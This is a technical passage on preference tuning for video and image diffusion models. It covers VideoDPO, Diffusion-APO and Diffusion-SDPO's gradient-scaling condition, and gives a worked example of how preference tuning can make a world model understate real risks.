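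Video generators usually learn from preferences about appearance instead. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) describes VideoDPO, which generates several videos for each prompt and ranks them with an automatic measure of visual quality and fit to the prompt. The ranking supplies the preferred and rejected videos for a diffusion version of DPO. As in Diffusion-DPO, the loss depends on the generator's distribution over videos for a prompt only through denoising errors.

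The survey lists instability and high cost as common problems. *Diffusion-APO* (2026) adds that video lacks robust reward models that reflect a consensus among viewers, which worsens drift in reinforcement learning. It therefore combines DPO on existing data with DPO on newly generated videos.

One cause of instability is visible in image models. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, found that Diffusion-DPO can make the model worse at restoring both the preferred and the rejected image, because the loss rewards only the difference between them. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two restoration errors, and let λ be the weight on the rejected image. A small step along $-(g_w - \lambda g_l)$ doesn't increase the preferred image's error as long as

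$$\lambda\, (g_w \cdot g_l) \le \|g_w\|^2$$

Diffusion-SDPO scales the rejected image's gradient by a factor λ to keep the preferred image's error from rising. If the rejected image's gradient is twice as long as the preferred image's and the two have a cosine similarity of 0.9, λ can be at most 0.56. The tests covered images, so the method's benefit for video is still a conjecture.

Preference tuning is also risky if the video model serves as a world model, because people may prefer futures that are unlikely to happen. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 10% chance that a robot will drop and break a glass, and viewers' ratings give a reward of −1 to videos in which the glass breaks and 0 to the others. At β = 0.5, the KL-regularised optimum shows the glass breaking in only 1.5% of videos. A planner that uses this model would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost seven, although a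 film-maker might want the same change. Developers who need both accurate predictions and preferred outcomes should put the preference in the planner's objective and tune the predictor only for accuracy.
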